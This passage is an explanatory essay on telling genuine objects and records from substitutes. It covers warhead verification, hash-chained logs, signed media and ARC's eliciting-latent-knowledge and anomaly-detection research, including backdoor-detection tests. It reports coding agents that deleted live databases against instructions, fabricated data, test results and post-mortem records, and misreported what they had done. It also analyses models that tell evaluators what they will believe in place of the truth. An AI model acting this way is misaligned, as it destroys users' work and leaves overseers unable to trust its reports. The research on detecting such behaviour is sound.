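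Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a way to do this in *Nature* in 2014. It compares the item with a template, which is a warhead that both sides accept as genuine:

1. The host works out how many neutrons, t, the template would let through to each detector in an array.
2. Out of the inspectors' sight, the host preloads each detector with a count of N − t, where N is a number that both sides have agreed.
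3. A neutron beam passes through the item, and s more neutrons reach each detector.
4. The inspectors read the totals, N − t + s. If the item matches the template, s is close to t and every detector reads about N.

Suppose N is 10,000 and the template lets 3,000 neutrons through to one detector, which the host preloads with 7,000. A genuine item brings the total to 10,000, give or take 100 for random variation. A hoax that lets 3,600 through brings it to about 10,600, which is very unlikely to be chance. *ZKPs* (2020) compares the method to laying a positive image over its negative, which leaves flat grey. The inspectors see the same flat result whatever the warhead's design.

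A dishonest host could preload the detectors so that a hoax passes. The host therefore prepares two arrays, and the inspectors choose at random which one goes behind the template and which behind the item. An array preloaded for the hoax gives the wrong totals behind the template, so a cheating host passes one round at most half the time, and ten rounds less than once in a thousand attempts. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reports a test of the idea on metal cubes.

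Even a very good measurement shows only that an item matches the template. If the template is a hoax, an identical hoax passes. The 2017 paper on resonance fluorescence acknowledges that every measurement of this type depends on the template's authenticity, which can't be established without classified knowledge of the stockpile's chain of custody, and it leaves the problem open. Authenticating the template by measurement would require another template. One suggestion is for inspectors to pick a warhead at random from a missile on active duty, since a country is unlikely to rely on dummies for its defence, and to keep it under seal from then on. Inspectors would then trust the template because of where it came from and how it had been kept.

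A match also doesn't show that the item is the particular warhead that stood in a certain bunker last year. This may not matter if the treaty only counts warheads, because destroying any real one leaves one fewer. Continuity does matter after the test, because the host could swap the verified warhead for a hoax on the way to the dismantling plant. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes to track declared warheads with cryptographic commitments, which let the host prove facts about its declaration without revealing the contents and prevent it from changing the declaration later. The commitments don't show that the declaration was true when it was made.

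### Hashes and logs

Computers routinely make perfect copies of digital files. A hash is a short string that a computer calculates from a file's contents, and changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash. As long as nobody can construct two files with the same hash, matching hashes show that two files have the same content, but not that a file has existed continuously. If somebody deletes a file on Monday and restores it on Friday, its hash is the same as if it had been there all week. Matching content is often enough, because a file, like Goodman's poem, is genuine whenever it has the right characters in the right order.

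An append-only log adds the order of events. Each entry eᵢ gets a hash that also depends on the hash before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)$$

In a hash-chained log, altering an entry changes its hash and every later one, so anybody who kept a copy of the latest hash can detect the change. If an outside service signs and dates that hash, the signature also shows that the entries existed by then. But checking the hashes can't reveal an entry that was false when written, or an event that nobody recorded. If no outsider has kept a hash, the operator can rewrite the log from any point.

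### Restored records and invented ones

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152*, the agent reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, although Lemkin had repeatedly told it not to change anything. It also produced fake data and fake test results. Tom's Hardware reported that the lost database had records on 1,206 executives.

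A news story in the AI Incident Database's *Report 6126* adds that the agent created more than 4,000 fictional users. CPO Magazine places the fake data before the deletion, among apparent attempts to hide bugs, though some headlines suggest the users were replacements for the lost records. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the real records himself, after the agent had told him that a rollback to an earlier version wouldn't work.

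A rollback and a set of invented records can both fill an empty table. The restored records depend on what Lemkin had collected, so if an executive's phone number had been different, the restored number would be too. Invented records depend on what names and numbers usually look like. Whether an evaluator notices depends on the check:

| Check | Records restored from a backup | Records made up by guesswork |
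|---|---|---|
| Is the number of records right? | Pass | Pass |
| Do the names and numbers look plausible? | Pass | Pass |
| Does the hash match one from the time of the backup? | Pass | Almost certain to fail |
| Are 50 random records correct? | Pass, if the originals were correct | Depends on the quality of the guesses |

If the guesses left only 12 of the 1,206 records wrong, checking 50 records would reveal an error only about 40% of the time.

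*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents mishandling files. A few are closer to substitution than Lemkin's case. One agent deleted a user's latest work, then brought back old files as a fake recovery. Another copied empty placeholders for documents in Apple's iCloud and deleted the originals, destroying 110 legal documents. Anyone who checked only the file names in the new folder would have found nothing missing. In 68% of the reports that describe how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had happened, and in 11% it gave a false account. Most users noticed the harm at once, but people can't report damage they never discover, so public reports probably make it look easier to spot than it is.

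*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) argues that if Replit had listed the database tool as destructive and logged each use along with any approval, the log would have shown that the deletion in Lemkin's case was a violation. An agent that deletes files through a general command line is harder to hold to account, because the log shows an unapproved command but not what it destroyed.

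Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem that itself records the effects of an agent's actions. It keeps snapshots as the agent works and holds the changes until the user accepts them. In 11 test tasks with hidden side effects, the agents found and undid the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three.

### Signed photographs and video

The main provenance system for media is Content Credentials, a standard from C2PA, a coalition of technology and camera companies. The camera calculates a hash of each picture and signs it with a secret key, and editing programs can add signed entries that list later changes. A valid signature shows that a device or program with that key signed the picture and that nobody has altered it since.

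Several camera makers and Google's Pixel 10 phone support the standard, but most existing cameras don't sign their pictures, and many websites remove the credentials from uploaded files, so a missing signature proves little. A valid signature can also mislead. In 2025 Nikon revoked its certificates after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign a picture that the camera's sensor hadn't captured.

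*Deepest Fakes* (Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky, 2026) describes a simpler trick of pointing a signing camera at a screen playing a fake. The signature is genuine, and the camera did record what was in front of it.

### Whether context and cross-examination are enough

Diamantis and colleagues' article in the *George Washington Law Review* is about fakes that cost nothing to make and that nobody can distinguish from authentic media by examining the content. They expect these "deepest fakes" to arrive because every new detector helps developers train a better generator. They are still optimistic about courts, which have always had to deal with evidence that is easy to fake, such as witness testimony. US courts require only enough evidence to support a finding that an item is what a party claims it is. The other side can then challenge the item, and jurors weigh it along with the other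 evidence.

This is consistent with the principle that no evaluator can tell identical observations apart, because the jury observes more than the video. Suppose a video shows a nephew leaving the vault with the diamond. Lawyers can ask who filmed it, why that person was there and where the nephew's phone was. As with the vault's sensors, the answers help most if they come from independent sources, and hardly at all if one person invented them.

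Little direct evidence exists on how courts are coping with deepfakes. In September 2024 Diamantis and colleagues found only twenty US cases that mentioned them, and no reported case in which a court had found a deepfake in the evidence. They recognise that this may only mean courts rarely catch them.

The optimistic argument also relies on opponents having their own access to the facts, which they lack when one system controls both the object and the records. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1673* describes a partial example from May 2026, which Google had not verified. A developer reported that a coding agent running on Gemini 3.5 had taken a live website down for 33 minutes, claimed to have restored it, and written false records of a consultation and a post-mortem. *Manipulated npm package triggers unsafe agent behavior* reports that these files made it look as if an internal process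 had approved the changes. The agent said it had written them to satisfy automatic rules requiring such documents, and a later analysis traced the behaviour to a third-party package.

Context exposed these records only because people had repaired the site by hand and knew that the agent hadn't. The SmartVault's owner has no such witness, because one AI system operates the doors, the cameras and the logs. The owner would need something outside that system's control, such as a seal it can't reach or an outsider's copy of yesterday's log hash.

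## Asking a predictive model why the object looks the same

An owner who could not watch the theft or any trustworthy record of it may still have one source of evidence, the AI system that chose the plan. The SmartVault's predictor predicts what the camera will show after the vault carries out a plan. If the plan leaves a glass copy on the pedestal, the predictor may have to represent the copy to predict the image correctly. The reporter that Christiano and colleagues proposed is meant to extract such facts from the predictor.

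They think the predictive model probably contains the facts, because it could hardly predict what a camera would show after tampering without working out that someone would tamper with it. A similar argument applies to a fake stone. Glass and diamond scatter light differently, so predicting the sparkle when somebody switches on a lamp an hour later requires information about which stone is there. The reporter also has an advantage over an evaluator that receives identical pictures, because its input is the predictor's internal state, which can differ between two histories that end in the same picture.

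### Two reporters that fit the same answers

Christiano and colleagues treat the predictor as having two parts. The first infers what is happening from the camera's recent images and the planned actions, and the second turns the result into a predicted video. The reporter is an extra output attached to the first part.

People can label only the cases they understand, so the obvious approach is to train the reporter on those. A weak AI runs the vault for a while, and people can follow everything it does, including any clumsy attempts to tamper with the sensors. The hope is that a reporter trained on these cases will still answer honestly when the AI's plans become too complicated for people to follow.

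To see how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that both the predictor and a person reason with a Bayesian network, a set of variables joined by arrows that show which depend on which. The person's network has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's network may have no such variable. It might instead have one for every point in space, whose value is whatever is at that point. Training could then produce either of two reporters:

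- The *direct translator* converts the predictor's picture of events into the person's terms. It goes through the points in space, finds the ones that contain the diamond, and checks whether they lie on the pedestal or in the robber's pack.
- The *human simulator* takes only the first part of the video, the planned actions and the predicted video. It works out what a person who saw these would believe, and gives that as its answer.

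For the question of whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, they would answer like this:

| What happens in the vault | A person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody comes in | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief leaves the pedestal empty | No | No | No |
| A thief leaves an obvious lump of glass | No | No | No |
| A thief leaves a convincing fake | Yes | No | Yes |

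Both reporters match the person's answers in the first three cases, so training on those cases gives no reason to prefer either. They differ only in the fourth, where the person is wrong. Adding that case to the training data would penalize the direct translator for answering correctly, because the person would label the case "yes."

If training produces the human simulator, the owner gains nothing, since a plan that fools people will also get a reassuring report. Christiano and colleagues also considered richer training data and ways of making training favour the direct translator, and described a possible failure of each. They want a method that works even in the worst case, so these failures give little idea of how often a reporter trained this way would be honest.

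### Two theorems about honest answers

In June 2026 Friedl and four co-authors stated the problem mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer *truthful* if it is correct and *honest* if it is what the agent thinks most likely. A football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time will occasionally give an honest answer that is wrong. But if the available information determines the correct answer and the agent is capable enough, the honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. Rewarding correct answers would then also reward honesty, if the evaluator knew which answers were correct.

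In training, the reward depends on the evaluator's verdict E rather than on the truth Y. An answer D earns 1 if D = E and 0 otherwise, so the answer with the highest expected reward is the verdict that the agent considers most likely:

$$D_{\text{best}} = \arg\max_y P(E = y \mid \text{what the agent observes})$$

The honest answer is instead

$$D_{\text{honest}} = \arg\max_y P(Y = y \mid \text{what the agent observes})$$

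Friedl and colleagues say that the evaluator makes *learnable mistakes* if these two answers differ somewhere in training. Suppose the agent is 95% sure that a stone is fake and 90% sure that the evaluator will call it original. Answering "original" then earns 0.9 on average, and answering "fake" earns 0.1. Random mistakes don't have this effect. If the evaluator errs at random one time in ten, the chance of the verdict "fake" is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86, so answering "fake" still earns more on average.

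Their first theorem is that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator, their more general term for the human simulator. An agent is robustly capable if it chooses the answers with the highest expected reward under every change in conditions. The proof uses an earlier result that such an agent must have an accurate model of its environment. The agent therefore believes the truth but gives the evaluator's mistaken answer.

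The second theorem covers an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. "Answer truthfully" and "match the evaluator" then earn the same reward throughout training. If the training method doesn't favor either of two agents that do equally well in training, it may produce one that matches the evaluator.

The second theorem is much weaker, because "may" could mean an even chance or one in a million. Real training methods also favor some solutions over others, for example those that are easiest to learn. This might even help in small artificial worlds, where the Alignment Research Center (ARC) saw very little reason to expect the human simulator to be easier to learn and thought that simply training a reporter should work. The first theorem is more worrying, because human raters do make predictable mistakes. How much those mistakes matter in practice depends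 on how close a real system comes to always earning the highest reward.

Both theorems also make the simplifying assumptions that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables and that each question clearly refers to one of them. They therefore don't cover the predictor that represents points in space and has no variable for the diamond. The first theorem holds for almost all tasks in which the best answer depends on the circumstances and the agent's answer affects nothing relevant except its own reward. A reporter that labels stored videos meets this condition on the effects of its answers, but one whose answers decide which plan the vault carries out may not.

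Economists have long known how to get people to reveal private information. For example, in a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidders do best by bidding what the object is worth to them. This works because the auctioneer hands over the object. But a reporter has to stay honest after training, when nobody rewards it for each honest answer.

The theorems cover feedback that depends only on an agent's behaviour. They don't rule out methods that examine its internal state, and Friedl and colleagues suggest giving feedback based on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. A developer who could recognise a direct translator by its computation would have a reason to prefer it even when its answers matched the simulator's.

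### Looking for an abnormal cause

ARC's main attempt to use the predictor's internal state is *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which Christiano described in 2022. Researchers collect cases in which they are confident that the diamond really stayed in place, and look for an explanation of how the predictor's calculations produce an undisturbed picture in those cases. When the predictor forecasts another undisturbed picture, they check whether the same explanation covers it.

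Ordinarily, the picture stays the same because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. That explanation fails if a thief swaps the diamond, and ARC argues that it fails even if the replica is perfect. The forces between a diamond's atoms resist small disturbances, but a swap is an enormous disturbance, and it leaves the same arrangement only because somebody planned it that way.

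If f(x) measures how strongly the model predicts an undisturbed diamond in situation x, ARC wants to know how much of the difference between f(x) and its usual average comes from the normal reasons. This differs from looking for unusual inputs, because the model may do an ordinary calculation for a strange-looking room or a strange one for a room that looks ordinary.

Nobody can hand the detector a list of good reasons, so ARC proposed a cautious rule. Suppose the predictor's undisturbed pictures in the trusted cases came about like this:

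| Reason the diamond appears undisturbed | Share of the pattern |
|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% |
| A lock stops the thief | 9.94% |
| A cleaner lifts it and puts it back | 0.05% |
| Somebody tampers with the camera | 0.01% |

Tampering accounts for a small share of the pattern because the predictor may give it some probability even if it never happened in the trusted cases. The owner doesn't know which reasons are bad, but is confident that the bad ones account for at most 0.1% of the pattern. Any set of reasons that covers at least 99.9% might then be the complete set of good ones. The detector raises an alarm if even one such set fails to explain the new case.

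The first two reasons together cover 99.94%, so the detector flags every case of tampering. It never flags a case in which the lock stopped the thief, because no set of reasons without the lock covers more than 90.06%. But it also flags the cleaner's visits, which are too rare for it to distinguish from tampering. ARC considers these false alarms mild and manageable.

The arithmetic is easy because the table's reasons are already separated and named. This isn't true of the reasons inside a neural network, and in 2022 ARC had no adequate definition of an "explanation". It was working on defining explanations, using them to detect anomalies, and finding them in real models, and it thought there was a good chance that the last would prove impossible. It hoped for something weaker than a proof, an argument that shows roughly how a model's parts combine to produce a pattern and that new information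 can overturn.

### Whether good new plans would set off the alarm

A detector that looks for unusual causes may also flag good ideas. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the trusted cases, a clever new defence is as unusual as a tampered camera. In a comment on ARC's post, Vaniver argued that important cases are typically like this. Nobody can check that a new drug cures a cancer "for the normal reason" if no earlier drug has cured it.

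Christiano replied that only part of the explanation has to be normal. The patient should *appear* healthy on camera for the normal reason, which is that the patient is healthy, but can *be* healthy for a completely new reason. To use this distinction, the detector must find where "the patient is healthy" occurs in the chain of causes.

ARC suggested using two sensors. These could be a camera pointed at the diamond and a pressure plate under it. In the trusted cases, the two agree because both depend on the diamond being there. A new defence keeps the diamond on the plate, so the sensors still agree for that reason. A thief who falsifies the readings has to falsify each one separately. An alarm could therefore ignore how the diamond was kept safe and respond only when the sensors agree for a reason other than the diamond being there.

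This approach handles false readings better than it handles substitutes. If a thief puts a replica of the right weight on the plate, both sensors still depend on one stone. The common cause of their readings is "a stone of this appearance and weight", and the replica fits that description. To catch the swap, the detector would also have to infer why today's readings match yesterday's.

David Matolcsi, who used to work on the project, is more doubtful in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*. He imagines a robber who sends a swarm of tiny robots to take the diamond, and an AI that defeats them with its own swarm. The diamond never leaves the vault, but almost everything else about the episode is unusual. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that a detector could flag tampering without also flagging this episode. He expects false alarms whenever a robber brings a slightly different drill, while colleagues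 thought only something more outlandish would cause them. He adds that the question may have no definite answer until somebody has a working detector.

According to Matolcsi, ARC's later answer relies on sensor tampering being fragile. Suppose the predictor could be used to find out what would happen if the AI carried out only some of its planned actions. If the AI carried out half of an honest defence, the defence might fail, and every camera would then show an empty pedestal. Half of a plan to falsify the cameras might leave one showing a diamond and another showing none. A plan is suspect if carrying out any part of it would make the cameras contradict each other in this way.

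Matolcsi calls this a clever idea but has four doubts about it. A plan with 40 actions has about a trillion possible subsets, although he thinks an efficient search could handle them. If the AI delegates the tampering to others, leaving out some of its own actions may never produce a contradiction. An honest AI could also look guilty. If a robber is attacking the cameras and the AI carries out only half of its defence, some cameras will give false pictures and others won't. ARC acknowledges this weakness and has no solution. He is most troubled that nobody knows how to implement the method or why ARC's kind of explanation would help.

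A physical swap might also pass the test. Every camera shows an empty pedestal if the plan stops after a thief has removed the diamond, and a stone if the plan runs to the end. The camera images are consistent with each other throughout because the thief changed the scene without tampering with the cameras.

ARC has often studied an easier problem, in which a slow, trusted model defines the right answer. The detector has to flag cases where a faster model's answer would differ, without running the slow one. Matolcsi doubts that this simplification helps much. His example is a strong chess program and a search through every possible game. The two often choose the same move, but he can't see how anyone would match the program's internal calculations to steps of the search.

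Other commenters asked whether an explanation of the model's calculations would stay tied to the real diamond. Ramana Kumar suggested that calculations that look like object permanence inside a model might behave like it only in the trusted cases. The explanation could then still apply after the diamond was gone. Christiano answered that the method needs only one explanation that covers the trusted cases but not the new case. He couldn't construct a concrete example where no such explanation exists, and asked others for one.

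### Tests on real models

Researchers have tested simpler versions of the idea. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and three co-authors, 2023) used computer-generated stories, each with questions about what happened, a "measurement" of the outcome and the true outcome. According to *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025), the benchmark set aside a trusted group of stories whose measurements were known to be right. The goal was to use these stories to detect false measurements in the rest, much as an owner might use days when the diamond was certainly safe.

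Johnston and colleagues trained two small language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer correctly when a question mentioned a character like "Alice" and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it mentioned one like "Bob". The detectors first received only easy questions with Alice-like characters. They then had to pick out the Bob-like cases among hard questions with names new to them. Earlier versions of the test used only the names Alice and Bob. Adding more names usually made detection harder, so earlier detectors had probably relied partly on the names.

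Most of the detectors used the models' *activations*, the numbers that pass between a network's layers. A typical detector measured how far a question's activations were from the average for the trusted questions, adjusting for how much they usually vary. Johnston and colleagues scored each detector by the probability that it would rate a random Bob case as more anomalous than a random Alice case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

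The detectors did well on arithmetic, averaging between 0.86 and 0.97 on each type of problem for both models. When the models had to judge whether a text was positive or negative, the detectors averaged 0.49 for Mistral and 0.53 for Llama. On questions about city populations, they averaged 0.91 for Mistral and 0.49 for Llama. Llama had learned the faulty rule in both of these tasks, unlike some others where it had not and there was nothing to detect. No detector worked on every task for both models.

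In many cases Alice and Bob would give the same answer for different reasons, just as an original diamond and a substitute give the same picture. The simple distance measure did about as well on these cases as on the others. For Mistral, it scored 0.83 on these cases and 0.79 on the others. So a model's activations can differ even when its answers are the same. However, the detectors may have been responding to the type of character rather than to the faulty reasoning.

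Adding more detectors of the same kind would probably not help much. Johnston and colleagues found that most activation-based detectors succeeded and failed on the same tasks, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 between some detectors. Methods that estimated how each part of the network affected the answer gave a somewhat different signal, but simply combining the two kinds did no better.

In April 2026, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani took a different approach in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. They make many small random changes to the model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, rather than looking for unusual activations. They record how each change affects the model's performance on trusted examples and its confidence in its answer to a new one. If the two rise and fall together, the model is probably using the same internal mechanisms for both.

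Suppose a model recognises aeroplanes by their wings. Damaging its wing detector will make it worse at recognising all ordinary pictures of aeroplanes. The damage will have less effect on a picture that the model classifies as an aeroplane only because somebody trained it to respond to a checkerboard pattern in the corner. An evaluator can detect the checkerboard picture because the effects of such changes on it correlate only weakly with their effects on trusted pictures.

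Keenan and colleagues tested this on planted behaviours, known as backdoors. For image models they used a score that is 0.5 if a defence changes nothing, and 1 if it blocks every backdoor without harming ordinary performance. Their method averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of backdoor and image collection, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier defence. The lead was small when backdoored pictures made up only 0.1% of the training data, with scores of 0.63 and 0.59. They set each alarm at the level that gave the best score, which an owner without known examples of backdoors couldn't do.

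The results for language models don't depend on the choice of alarm threshold. On Johnston and colleagues' scale, the new method scored between 0.98 and 1.00 on every backdoor. When the model had to infer the trigger from context, the best of the older detectors scored only 0.76. On a model trained to make its backdoor harder to detect from activations, the older detectors scored at most 0.91, while the new method scored 1.00.

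These scores are impressive, but a backdoor is easier to distinguish from normal behaviour than a theft is. A backdoor is a separate response that somebody has added to the model, whereas a predictor might use the same knowledge of light and solid objects for an original and a fake. ARC recognised in 2022 that backdoors are more artificial than the distinction it cares about, and suggested a closer test. In a simple grid world, a robot pushes rocks and a diamond around while two cameras record colours and a pressure plate measures weight. The detector has to distinguish cases where the diamond stayed from cases where other objects of the right colour and weight replaced it.

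The new method also needs many more calculations than checking activations does, so Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to confirm alarms from a detector that needs fewer. It requires examples in which both the model's answers and the mechanism behind them are trustworthy, although it still worked fairly well when up to 5% of those examples contained the backdoor.

As with any other test for swaps, even a very good detector would give mostly false alarms if swaps were rare enough. A search over plans would also tend to find the swaps that the detector misses.

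### How well researchers can read a model's internals

Both the reporter and the anomaly detector would be easier to build if researchers understood neural networks in detail. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) describes how researchers in 2023 began to match concepts to combinations of neurons, the simple units that make up a network. The matches later proved vaguer than they had seemed. A combination labelled "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, and different teams found different combinations in the same model. In practical tasks such as detecting lies, the matches generally did no better than simpler methods.

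Two leading groups have since changed direction. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, reported that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from reverse-engineering whole networks to solving particular safety problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced a similar change at Anthropic on 3 December 2026. The team had aimed to break models into parts people could understand, and now focuses on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

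Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that translating its internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though its team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. These tools are increasingly needed because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

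A translation of internal activity into text is close to what Christiano and colleagues wanted from a reporter, and it could fail in the same way. If people check the translations only in cases they understand, a translator that produces whatever people find convincing could pass. Staged cases help, because the researchers who arrange a swap know the truth even if the people who rate the video don't. But researchers can't stage a kind of swap that nobody has thought of.

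Some researchers are more optimistic about understanding the parts. In autumn 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued that networks are much tidier than most of the field believed. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that roughly 90% of the units examined had one main job. Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* reviews the reactions. Some people called it a historic moment, while some interpretability researchers thought the work was merely fine. Mowshowitz considers it an important advance but doesn't expect it to solve interpretability soon. Finding a unit whose main job is to represent fakes would help the diamond's owner, but the information that this particular stone is a substitute might be spread over thousands of units, each with a clear job.

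### If the model never represents the swap

All these methods assume that the predictor represents the swap somewhere. That is plausible for a glass copy, which will eventually look wrong under the right lamp, but much less so for a perfect replica. Lehmann and colleagues' work on memory implies that a predictor of camera images need not represent a swap that will never affect those images. It may learn that certain vault actions leave the picture unchanged without representing the reason.

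The direct translator would then have nothing to translate. It might answer that the diamond is still there. By Friedl and colleagues' definition, that answer would be honest because it would match what the predictor treats as most likely, but it would be false because the predictor was wrong. If the predictor had no concept that corresponds to "the same diamond", it would be unclear what an honest answer was, and Friedl and colleagues leave that problem open.

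An anomaly detector wouldn't flag the substitute either. Christiano accepts this, and would conclude that the model doesn't know anything odd is happening if every small explanation of its behaviour in the trusted cases also covers the new case. Kumar objected that this makes the approach impossible to refute, since any failure could be explained by saying the model didn't know. Christiano replied that researchers can look for models that plainly rely on a distinction no explanation captures. They can also test finished detectors on backdoors and tampered sensors.

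He illustrated such a search with an example from arithmetic. If n is a prime number, then xⁿ and x leave the same remainder when divided by n, for every whole number x. This gives a quick test for primes, but a few other numbers, such as 561, pass it by coincidence. A number can thus pass for two different reasons, which a small addition to the test can tell apart. If n is an odd prime, the only numbers below n whose squares leave a remainder of 1 when divided by n are 1 and n − 1. But 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1, so 561 isn't prime. In every case Christiano knew of where a calculation could give the same result through two clearly different mechanisms, there was an efficient way to tell them apart. He had no proof that there always is one, and was looking for counterexamples.

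The owner may be able to prevent the problem by having the predictor forecast more things, such as the weight of the thief's bag or what a camera at the exit would show. The location of the original would then affect the predictor's score, so training would favor representing that location. ARC suggested something similar for its grid world, where the model would also predict details of the scene that people can't interpret. The owner would need the extra sensors during training, but perhaps not in every vault afterwards.

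To check whether the predictor's internal state contains information about a swap, researchers could stage many swaps, record that state each time, and use the true labels to train a simple program to tell these states from those recorded with undisturbed diamonds. If the program succeeds on new staged cases, the predictor holds the information, and the remaining problem is getting an honest report of it when nobody knows the answer. If the program fails, the predictor may hold the information in a form the program can't read, or may not hold it at all. ARC suspected in 2022 that if training can't produce an honest reporter even with correct labels, no method of eliciting the model's knowledge would work.
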